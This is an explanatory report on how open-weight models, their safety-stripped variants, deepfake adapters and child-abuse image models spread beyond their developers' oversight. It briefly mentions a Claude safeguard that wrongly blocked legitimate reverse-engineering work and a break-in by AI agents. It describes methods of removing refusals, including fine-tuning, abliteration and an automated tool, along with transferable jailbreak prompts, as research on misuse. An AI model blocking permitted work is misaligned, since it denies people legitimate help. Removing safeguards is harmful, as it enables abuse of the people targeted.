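# How modified AI models and instructions for misusing them spread beyond the developer's knowledge

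## What does it mean for a model to spread without its developer's knowledge?

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president, the US Department of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) warned that AI models whose files are open to the public are easy to distribute. The original models, the "augmented, offshoot models" that people build from them, and instructions for exploiting either can therefore spread and do harm "without developer knowledge". NTIA was discussing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and said only that open models "could possibly" raise the risk from them. But the same reasoning applies beyond weapons, because models are easy to copy and alter, and the developer doesn't see either happen. Each of these claims has its own evidence, and the one about what the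 developer sees needs the most qualification.

### Copying and altering

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine what it produces for a given input. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, even if the licence restricts how they can be used. With hosted access, the operator instead keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests through a web page or a programming interface. The operator can log, filter or refuse each request.

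Copying weights is like copying any other large file. The first LLaMA language models, which Meta announced in February 2023, came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. At the usual two bytes per weight, the files are roughly 14 to 130 gigabytes. A model hub such as Hugging Face, where people download models, can delete its own copy, but anyone who already has the file can share it another way. Mistral AI, for example, published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. GitHub, the code-hosting company, argued in its comment to NTIA that most of what people post online stays obscure, and that a file becomes widely available only where platforms help others find it. So a copy can survive almost anywhere, but how widely it spreads still depends a good deal on a few large sites.

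Altering a model takes more skill than copying one, but far less money than building one. The most common method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. People fine-tune models to handle a minority language or a company's own documents, and some do it to remove restrictions. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) traces the research that keeps making fine-tuning cheaper. Much of the saving comes from adapters, small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour when loaded with it. The best-known technique for making them, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only the added ones. On OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number to train by a factor of about 10,000, to roughly 18 million,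 and the result seemed to perform as well as full fine-tuning. A later method, which also stores the model's weights at lower precision, cut the memory needed for fine-tuning by a factor of 15.

People can change a released model without new training examples by compressing it, pruning some of its weights, or merging it with other models. The result is a variant, which NTIA calls an "offshoot".

Most developers give their models safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In an open-weight model, the effects of that training are stored in the same file as the rest of the model, and fine-tuning can undo them. NTIA cited an October 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, a later Meta model, for less than $200 while keeping its performance. Fine-tuning can also add a dangerous ability that the developer left out. The Johns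 Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model of DNA and proteins, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses. The center concluded that a developer's decision to withhold a capability is "far from final".

Instructions spread even more easily than models because they are only text. The usual example is the jailbreak prompt, which is written to make a model answer a request that its safety training taught it to refuse. Jailbreak prompts work on hosted models as well as open ones, and a method that researchers found on Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4 and Claude, whose weights are not public. The operator of a hosted model can partly defend against these prompts by screening what users send, but screening does not work reliably once users hold the weights themselves.

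### What the developer can still see

Anthropic offers its Claude models only through hosted access. In 2026 it disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic could do this because the requests went through a system it oversees, whereas the developer of an open-weight model receives no data when someone runs the model at home.

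Many people run open weights on machines rented from a cloud company. According to NTIA, they can do this without sharing data with the model's developer, just as they can on a home machine. But the cloud company may be able to see or stop things that the developer cannot. How much it sees depends on its terms and on whether the customer rents a bare machine or buys answers from a model that the cloud company runs. The lower two rows of the table assume that the weights are public.

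| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | Whether it can patch the model | Whether it can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | Requests and answers, so far as it keeps and checks records | Yes, for all users at once | Yes, for one account or for everyone |
| Another company's servers | Nothing by default; the host may have records | Only by publishing a new version, which the host or customer may ignore | Not directly; it can ask the host to take the model down |
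| A private computer | Nothing, unless the user publishes a variant or its output | Only by publishing a new version, which the user may ignore | No |

In the middle row, the developer has more leverage over some models than others. Large or heavily used models are more likely to need commercial data centres, and NTIA said this could affect whether legal tools such as takedown requests work. That leverage weakens as the models that fit on private machines improve. Meta claimed in its LLaMA paper that the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted the passage in *24th February 2023*, on the day of the announcement. By late 2026 he was running a 27-billion-weight open model on his laptop.

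According to NTIA, altered models are hard to monitor unless the person who made them uploads them publicly. Many people do, and CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under a single search term for models with their refusals removed. A developer that looks can therefore find a good share of the published variants, but it cannot find the unpublished ones or see what anyone does with either kind. The phrase "without developer knowledge" is almost literally true of how the variants are used, but only partly true of the variants themselves.

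Some users want open weights because developers can't see how the models are used. Hospitals and banks, for example, can work on confidential records without sending them to an AI company. Hugging Face used open-weight models for a different reason in 2026, when it was investigating a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents. The guardrails on advanced Claude models had misclassified its reverse-engineering work as an attack and blocked it. Any scheme that made all use visible to developers would disadvantage these users too.

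### The LLaMA leak

A developer can lose track of a model without choosing to make it public. When Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in *Introducing LLaMA*, it said it would decide case by case which researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could have the weights. It would provide them under a noncommercial research licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

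This arrangement lasted a week. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on Friday 3 March, and that copies spread by BitTorrent. Someone also filed a request on Meta's GitHub page to add the torrent link there. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) repeated a description of the event as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

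Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all" because it was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the same imbalance. Stanford researchers withheld the weights of Alpaca, their LLaMA variant, while they discussed the matter with Meta, but people with bad intentions had no reason to wait for those discussions to end.

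In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the full LLaMA model had become available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight". They asked what Meta had done to track the model's "distribution, repurposing, and end use", and requested copies of any takedown notices. Meta could in principle have tracked the part of the distribution that happened in public. Going by NTIA's later account of open weights, no developer could have known much about end use.

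The LLaMA leak is weak evidence of harm. The misuse of LLaMA itself that the senators could cite was people generating profiles and automating conversations on the dating app Tinder, and they conceded that the full scope of abuse "remains to be seen". They also granted that open models help outsiders find and fix vulnerabilities. The leak does show how quickly a model can spread. Meta vetted the first recipients but could not control who got the model after them, and people can copy and use a leaked file just as they can one that a company gives away.

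### What NTIA concluded in 2024

An executive order in October 2023 asked the Commerce Department to weigh the risks and benefits of open weights, and NTIA gathered 332 public comments before responding. It assessed marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do without it, by comparing open models with closed models, with other technologies such as search engines, and with the open models already in circulation. The last comparison matters because a release "cannot feasibly be reversed", so restrictions work mainly on models that have not yet been released.

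Measured this way, most of the risks were unclear. NTIA called the added danger of cyberattacks uncertain and found assessments of disinformation mixed. It did conclude that open models increase the risk of sexual images of children and intimate images of people who had not consented, because they let people produce so much material so quickly. It reached this conclusion even though the image generators involved were smaller than the models it had formally set out to study.

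NTIA wrote in 2024 that no current model, open or closed, gave uplift (practical help) with mass-casualty weapons beyond what people could already find on the internet. That finding can't be assumed to hold for the models of 2026. NTIA warned that later models might pose such risks, and admitted that its evidence offered "relatively little insight" into future releases.

In a fact sheet issued on 30 July, NTIA (2024) advised monitoring for risks and not restricting the open weights of existing systems. It held that the evidence at the time neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out permanently. It also worried that a ban would cut off research that might settle the question, and that models from other countries would pose the same risks anyway. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing partly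 that openness helps defenders find flaws. CBS News reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder.

Under the monitoring plan in the chapter *Recommendations*, officials would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a threshold is crossed and the added risk substantially outweighs the added benefit. For each risk they would keep a file with one or more early indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a list of possible responses.

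An appendix to NTIA's main report works through one example, the risk that a model helps a single person build a weapon. Evaluators would assess how much specialist education that person still needs when using the model, from a doctorate down to none, and how hard the materials are to buy. They would then use a grid to match the two answers to policy options, which include doing nothing, restricting certain classes of model, and restricting the materials. If someone with a master's degree could build the weapon with the model's help and supplies that a specialist firm sells without legal restriction, officials should consider restricting either the models or the supplies. NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left the real thresholds to subject experts.

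NTIA acknowledged that the plan's weak point is timing, because proof that a model is dangerous may come only after its release, when no one can recall it. It proposed treating closed models as an early warning and measuring the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its arrival in an open one. That runway can be short. Moonshot, a Chinese company, says that its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the best American models overall but outperformed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If Moonshot's own figures are correct, officials had little or no runway for that skill.

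NTIA also conceded that the US government did not then have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them. More staff would help the government test models and track the gap between closed and open ones. They would help less with counting the people, organisations and systems that use a model, which NTIA also lists as a factor to weigh, because no developer or agency has logs of use for a model that runs on private computers.

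## How does one released model become thousands of variants?

Variants are easier to count than users because many people who make them upload them to the same few sites and record which model they started from. These records show that one person usually alters a model, another converts it into a convenient file, and a third builds the chatbot or tool that people use.

### From release to application

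Most variants come from ordinary software work. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 146 models on Hugging Face that descend from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Of the 18 direct descendants, five were fine-tuned models and 13 were quantised copies, which store each weight in fewer bits to make the file smaller. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own, but the tree now spans five generations. Some other lineages on the site span nearly 40 generations.

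Models stripped of their safeguards follow the same route. The developer uploads the weights to a hub with a licence and a model card, a page that describes the model and its limits. Some developers make people log in before they can download. Somebody else then alters the model so that it stops refusing requests, and uploads the result under a new name. The new upload doesn't necessarily require a login, as Sokhansanj (2025) notes in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, so people can get the altered model without the checks that the developer put on the original.

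In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs calls the people who alter released models "producers." Some producers fine-tune a model on examples in which it always complies. Others edit the weights directly to suppress refusals, which is known as abliteration. Others merge a model whose refusals have been removed with a more capable one.

Redistributors then repackage the producers' models into compressed formats that suit home computers. Most have not altered any model themselves. 10a Labs saw no sign that they coordinate with producers, and they find the files on the hub like anyone else. Some take requests from users.

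Someone may then upload a repackaged model to the catalogue of Ollama, a program for running models at home, or to a similar registry. Users can then download and start the model with a single command. Programmers can also write a chatbot, hacking tool or document reader that uses the model without handling the weights themselves. Some connect the model to Telegram, the messaging app, so that the end user only has to open a chat.

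10a Labs followed one model through most of these steps. The French company Mistral AI released the original model, which has 24 billion weights, and was not involved in the later steps. A commercial service that sells access to 144 AI models paid the maker of a popular family of stripped models to produce a version that rarely refuses requests. Other people then posted 73 repackaged copies of that version on Hugging Face, and 77 repositories (project folders) on GitHub use either the altered model or the commercial service.

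People who use a stripped model through such a service are relying on hosted access again, which seems unusual. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one stripped model among 529 models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models. Most people who want a stripped model have to get the weights.

### Why copies cost so little

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes up. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. An adapter with 40 million weights takes up 80 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. The last column of the table gives the download time on a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

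| File | Weights | Bits per weight | Size | Download time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 8 billion | 16 | 16 GB | About 21 minutes |
| Repackaged copy | 8 billion | 4 | About 4 GB | About 5 minutes |
| Adapter | 40 million | 16 | 80 MB | About 6 seconds |

Compression makes a model somewhat less accurate because it rounds every weight. Four bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. Common formats limit the loss by storing a scaling factor for each small group of weights, which makes the actual file slightly larger than 4 gigabytes. Sokhansanj judges compressed models good enough for most practical purposes.

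These sizes suit the computers people have at home. The most common model in Sokhansanj's collection of stripped models had 8.1 billion weights, and the most common repository size was 15.8 gigabytes, about the size expected at 16 bits per weight. He notes that mid-range graphics cards have 16 to 24 gigabytes of memory. A 16-gigabyte model would leave almost no working memory on the smaller cards, but the 4-bit copy fits easily. More than half of the repositories he collected contain files in GGUF, a format that lets a computer use its ordinary memory when the graphics card's memory runs out, though the model then runs more slowly. 10a Labs found a similar preference for small models, with 41% of its entries between 3 and 8 billion weights.

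Repackaging takes no training, so one person can automate it and repackage thousands of models. The hub stores the results, and anyone can download them. Adapters are even easier to distribute, since someone who already has the full model can change how it behaves by downloading a file one two-hundredth its size. A hundred adapters for the 8-billion-weight model would together take up 8 gigabytes, half as much space as the model.

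### What happens to licences and documentation

A variant keeps most of what its parent learned in training, but often loses the parent's documentation. Laufer and colleagues studied this in a snapshot of all 1.86 million models then public on Hugging Face. They used the site's records for each model, including its licence, languages and the parent that the uploader named.

The licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 links between a parent model and a child model, or about 48,000 cases. To see whether the changes had a direction, the researchers took the 20 most common licences and compared how often models switched each way between every pair. They then looked for the ranking of licences that fitted the most switches. The best ranking ran from restrictive licences to permissive ones and fitted 84% of all the changes. If the changes had been random, even a good ranking would have fitted only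 about half.

Google's licence for its Gemma models was among the more restrictive. It requires anyone who passes on a variant to include a copy of the agreement, and it forbids uses such as sexual chatbots. Models under this licence most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, two common software licences with no such conditions. Some models under a noncommercial licence also switched to MIT, which lets anyone sell them.

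Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pull towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. But carelessness could produce much the same pattern. About 30% of derivative models have a card with a phrase showing that software wrote at least part of it. A licence field filled in by habit also looks the same in the data as one changed on purpose. Either way, anyone who downloads the variant sees a permissive licence and may never learn what the original developer prohibited.

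When both parent and child have a model card, the child's is also shorter, by about 5,000 characters on average, or roughly half. Two models made from the same parent tend to have records more similar to each other's than to the parent's, which suggests that people who modify models keep making the same kinds of change. For example, many replace a large model's long list of supported languages with only English.

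All of this covers only the links that uploaders chose to record. If a modifier doesn't name the parent model, the variant looks unrelated. The site's data also can't show whether a variant still refuses what its parent refused, because they describe only how the model is labeled. Counts of safety-stripped models have to rely on the same names, tags and model cards.

### The 10a Labs count

10a Labs has published the most detailed count so far, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched Hugging Face with 43 terms that strongly suggest a stripped model and 12 more that do so only in context, including some in Chinese and Japanese. It also collected everything that 15 prolific producers had posted. This gave 17,727 candidates.

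GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then sorted the candidates into categories and rejected 30.3% of them as false matches. That left 12,360 repositories:

| Category | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original safety-stripped models | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies | 8,164 |
| Merged models | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safety training | 178 |

The weakest part of the method is the sorting, which GPT-5 did in a single pass. No person checked a sample, and 10a Labs didn't measure how many models the search missed or how many it wrongly kept. Some evidence suggests that GPT-5 is good at similar work. When Sokhansanj used it to judge whether models had complied with harmful requests, it agreed with his own reading in 99.3% of 300 cases. But that task was easier, because GPT-5 could read the models' answers and didn't have to work out from a name and a few tags what somebody had done to a model.

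The figures also count repositories rather than distinct sets of weights. If two people upload the same file, it counts twice, while a repository with several versions of a model counts once. 10a Labs looked only at Hugging Face for models and at public GitHub projects for applications. It left out ModelScope, a Chinese hub, as well as private repositories and files that people share directly. The totals are best read as a rough measure of what is public on these two sites.

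### Many producers, few redistributors

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers of stripped models and at least 1,011 redistributors. Only 24% of the producers also redistribute. Production is spread widely, with 61% of producers having published only one stripped model, though the 22 most active accounts made 31% of the originals.

Copying is much more concentrated. Three accounts posted 52% of the 8,164 repackaged copies. The largest posted 2,905. It runs a partly automated process and takes public requests, which have led to about 3,000 discussions. The next largest posted 936, choosing models whose descriptions contained words associated with removing refusals. Its profile has since disappeared from Hugging Face. The third posted 364, a small share of the more than 26,000 models of all kinds it has converted. Its owner claims to belong to the same team as the largest account, so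 the three accounts may represent only two groups.

Each original has 2.4 repackaged copies on average, but the number varies widely. Many stripped models attract little interest, while a few end up in dozens of places. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other people, or more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9.

Producers work with whatever models are popular. About 57% of the repositories derive from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones. Meta's Llama accounts for more than half of the Western share. In the first quarter of 2024, only 1% of new repositories derived from Chinese models. By the second quarter of 2025 the share was 55%, and it has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of the growth came from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. 10a Labs thinks producers chose Qwen because it was widely available,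 not because they preferred Chinese models. Two of the most active producers still work mainly with Western models, which fits that explanation.

### What an automated tool changed

Until late 2025, according to 10a Labs, removing a model's refusals required a working knowledge of its internals. Then the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann published a free tool that automates the job. The Financial Times reported using it to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, in an article republished by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Weidmann told the Financial Times he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

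The tool quickly increased uploads. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. Producers published about 89 originals a month over the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The tool probably doesn't account for the whole increase. It was used to make 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, about 155 of the 338 originals a month came from other methods, still well above the earlier rate of 89. Some of those 155 may also have been made with the tool, because 10a Labs found no sign of the method used for 21% of all originals and couldn't link another 17% to a particular tool. Sokhansanj, whose data end in September 2025, found that growth in new stripped models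 was slowing by then. That makes it more likely that the tool, rather than growth already under way, caused much of the jump.

The tool also seems to have kept people publishing models. About 49% of those who used it published only one, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning, even though the tool's users had had less than five months to publish a second.

### From files to applications

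To find out what people build with these models, 10a Labs searched GitHub for the names of known stripped models and for words that describe such applications. It narrowed 44,705 candidate repositories to 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to a stripped model. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs 16%. Smaller groups included sexual role-play and coding tools. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results for any search, so the count probably misses many applications, especially those in Chinese and Japanese.

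10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious because they were designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, or because their content specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the other 1,232 ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The "malicious" label describes a program's purpose and doesn't show that anyone has used it to commit a crime. Most of the projects are obscure. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in total, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, or about seven each.

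About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise accelerated in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool came out, so a larger supply of stripped models can't have started it. 10a Labs gives more weight to Ollama, which was maturing at the time. About 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their documentation, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of stripped models powers 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to that family's place in Ollama's catalogue. Ollama is a plausible explanation for the rise, but programmers were building more AI applications of every kind in 2025, which may account for some of it.

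10a Labs concludes from this that redistributors matter more than their technical contribution suggests. In its view, a model that nobody has compressed and copied to other accounts is not really available to application builders at scale. Sokhansanj's download figures seem to contradict this. In his data, 47.5% of repositories were labelled as compressed, but these received only 10.1% of recorded downloads. Most downloads went to models that appeared to be at full precision.

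His data don't settle the matter, however. Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and treated unlabeled models as uncompressed. He recorded 9.2 million downloads for the account that 10a Labs identifies as the largest redistributor, but only about 4.3 million for all the repositories he counted as compressed, so he probably put many compressed copies in the wrong group. His figures also leave out downloads from Ollama. The applications on GitHub are better evidence of what programmers use, and they support 10a Labs' view, at least for that group of users.

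### Why other counts differ

Published counts of safety-stripped language models range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000, mostly because people chose to count different things. None of these counts was meant to cover image models, which have their own hubs and kinds of variant.

| Who counted | What they counted | When | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Original stripped models | To March 2026 | 3,471 |
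| 10a Labs | Originals, copies, merged models and datasets | To March 2026 | 12,360 |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories that match a broad list of keywords | To September 2025 | 8,608 |
| NPR | Models altered by abliteration | May 2026 | More than 6,000 |
| Weidmann | Models made with his tool | May 2026 | More than 3,500 |

Sokhansanj didn't separate originals from copies, so his count of 8,608 repositories is more comparable to 10a Labs' 12,360, which includes copies, than to its 3,471 originals. He also searched more loosely. He kept doubtful cases, and his keywords included "roleplay", which people use for models that write interactive fiction and may still refuse harmful requests. 10a Labs threw out almost a third of its candidates as false matches. If the same share of Sokhansanj's repositories were false matches, about 6,000 would remain.

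Keyword searches can also miss models, because a producer doesn't have to advertise what a model will do. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) instead mapped how models relate to one another and trained a system on a small set of known examples to identify others by their place in the map. 10a Labs reports that they found about 11,000. This method can catch stripped models with innocent names, but each result is an inference from a model's relationships to other models.

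NPR reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026) that Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 models altered by abliteration, up from about 600 in 2024, but didn't explain how they were counted. The story also cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, which found that such models now outnumber those stripped of safeguards in other ways. NPR's figure leaves out models stripped by fine-tuning, and it may well include repackaged copies, since these usually keep the original's name. CBS News' count of more than 8,000, also from a single search term, has the same weaknesses.

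Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 models, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. 10a Labs' data imply only about 800 originals made with the tool by early March. Output may have risen sharply in the eleven weeks between the two counts. Weidmann may also have counted repackaged copies. At 2.4 copies per original, 800 originals and their copies would make about 2,700 repositories, which is much closer to his number. Nobody appears to have checked his claim independently, and he has an interest in showing that the tool is popular.

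A count of repositories doesn't show how well the models work either. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cautions that abliteration can make a model measurably worse and that its results are uncertain for the largest and most capable models. Sokhansanj tested 20 stripped models and 5 unaltered ones on 50 harmful requests. On average, the stripped models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. About 3% of the stripped models' answers were errors or nonsense, and none of the unaltered models' were. 10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the stripped models' compliance, which appears to come from an earlier version of Sokhansanj's article.

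So the labels are broadly accurate, at least for the 20 models Sokhansanj tested. But he tested only harmful requests and checked whether the models answered them, not whether the answers were correct. A stripped model could do well on his test even if it had become worse at writing code or solving problems, which is the kind of loss CTC Sentinel refers to.

Downloads give some idea of demand. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 repositories in his collection by September 2025, with no data for about a tenth of them. One ordinary model, a version of Qwen with 7 billion weights, had 38.4 million alone. The collection made up less than half a percent of the more than 2 million models then on Hugging Face.

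Downloads are even more concentrated than copying. The top five accounts received 60.6% of downloads, and the top twenty received 85.8%. The article's abstract gives 60.6% as the share of the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65 accounts, but the detailed results show that it is the share of the top five. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people download a model, and someone who runs one on rented machines may download it again each time a new machine starts, so the number of people behind the 43.1 million downloads could be much smaller.

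## How do variants that depict real people and children spread?

Altered image models are easier to study than altered language models because uploaders usually name the person a model depicts. An image variant's title is often just an actress's name, while the title of a language model stripped of its safeguards might include "uncensored", which shows what the model will do but not whom it might harm.

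Most of these variants are adapters. Image models such as Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, learn how people look in general from huge numbers of pictures. An adapter only has to add what distinguishes one person, so its maker needs few photographs. Anyone who loads it with the base model can generate unlimited deepfakes, which are pictures of that person in situations that never happened.

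The best-known source of these adapters was Civitai, a site where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. By November 2024, it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026).

### Counting models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute collected all 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024. People had downloaded these models 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. The paper's introduction rounds this up to "more than 15 million", but its detailed results give the lower figure. About 80% of the models were tagged as LoRA adapters.

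Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached a similar total using Civitai's own marker for models of real people, which doesn't depend on the uploader choosing the right tag. In January 2025 the marker appeared on 33,804 of the site's 221,304 adapters, or 15.27%. The two collections overlap but may not contain all the same files, so the full number may be higher than either count.

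Many of these files depict the same people. To count the individuals, Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the file names and asked three language models to identify each person. They kept an answer only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, and adult performers came second among women.

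This method misses private individuals, because a language model can't recognise someone with no public record. Some of the people depicted on Civitai were barely public figures. Hawkins and colleagues found more than 1,000 "Celebrity" models with Instagram tags, including one of a person with fewer than 10,000 followers. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* described a paid request for a model of someone with no significant public presence.

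The Oxford study's best-known figure, that 96% of the models depict women, comes from a smaller sample. The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, an image model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They dropped variants with few downloads and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 to decide which depicted real people.

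| Base model and site | Variants examined | Variants of real people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 | 11% |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 | 14.5% |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% |

These rows add up to 2,081 variants of real people. The paper gives 2,083 because of a small addition error in its count of women, but the share of women is 96.4% either way. That figure covers only fairly popular variants of two model families. The share was similar in the larger collection, where 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups.

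Hawkins and colleagues think Flux made models of real people easier to produce. Monthly uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then 44.3% of the Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people. The timing fits their explanation, although the site was also growing quickly.

They also report that making an adapter of a person can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a high-end home graphics card. They didn't test this themselves, but took the number of photographs from uploaders' notes and guidance on Civitai and the time from an online video. Some of the most popular models used around 200 photographs. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't measure how realistic the results were. They found that 2,804 accounts had uploaded at least one "Celebrity" model, and about half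 of those had uploaded only one, which suggests that making an adapter doesn't require much expertise. The most active account had uploaded 975.

It is harder to say how many of these models people use for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy", but only 0.2% "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw" (not safe for work). At the time, Civitai allowed models of real people but banned sexual pictures of those people on the site, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* describes how its reporter joined online communities that trade in nonconsensual pornography and saw members combine these models with sexually explicit ones on their own or rented machines. This shows that people do this, but nobody can work out from tags or downloads how common it is.

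### Models made to depict abused children

Models made to produce sexual images of children circulate mostly in closed forums. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for photorealistic depictions of minors on the two sites they examined. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and was removing about five to ten models a month. However, Wagner and Cetinic found that, among popular files whose training captions they could read, roughly 5.6% had captions with terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. Automatic captioning tools that borrow their vocabulary from an anime image board probably generated many of these captions, so the terms don't show what the uploader intended.

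Most of what outsiders know about the closed forums comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity legally permitted to view and assess such material. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 models available on one dark web forum, according to the foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). Some reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims, and others depicted child actors, influencers and young sports celebrities.

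The charity had already documented free adapters trained on images of a victim it calls Olivia. Her abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and people can still use the adapters to make new images of her as a child.

The count of 202 covers a single forum, so it gives only a minimum for the total. The charity can't see files that people keep offline or exchange over encrypted networks. It reports that some model-sharing threads on these forums had tens of thousands of views.

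In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before. It placed 65% of the AI-generated videos in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw. Its earlier release, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), noted that the AI videos often include real, recognisable victims.

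The charity's figure of a 26,385% rise in videos is arithmetically correct, but it is so large mainly because the charity counted only 13 such videos in 2024. The number of reports containing realistic AI material grew much less, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can contain many videos. Analysts also search for material themselves, so the totals depend partly on where they look.

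Other features of the method lower the count. Analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or the file's metadata indicates this. The most convincing fakes may therefore be counted as photographs.

None of these figures shows how many items came from altered open models. The charity calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for this purpose because they run offline and nobody moderates them. It bases this largely on what offenders write to one another. Some forums ban members who try to use hosted services, for fear that the operator could identify them. Some image files also record which model and adapter produced them, though people can delete that information. This is good evidence that altered open models matter a great deal here, and it supports NTIA's 2024 conclusion about such images, but it doesn't establish what share of the items these models produced.

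### Civitai's ban and the copies that followed

Civitai tightened its rules on real people in stages. It had let users post "bounties", requests with a reward for whoever fulfils them best, and in August 2024 it barred bounties for depictions of real people. Ghosh and colleagues collected all 4,847 public bounties available from October 2023 to January 2025. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to find likely requests for depictions of real people, and a human reviewer confirmed 323, 289 of them for depictions of women. Such requests continued after the ban, and some were still on the site when the researchers wrote their paper.

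Civitai also enforced its milder measures unevenly. Its notice that only non-sexual images were allowed appeared on 86% of the 299 requests without explicit content, but on only 14 of the 24 explicit ones (58%).

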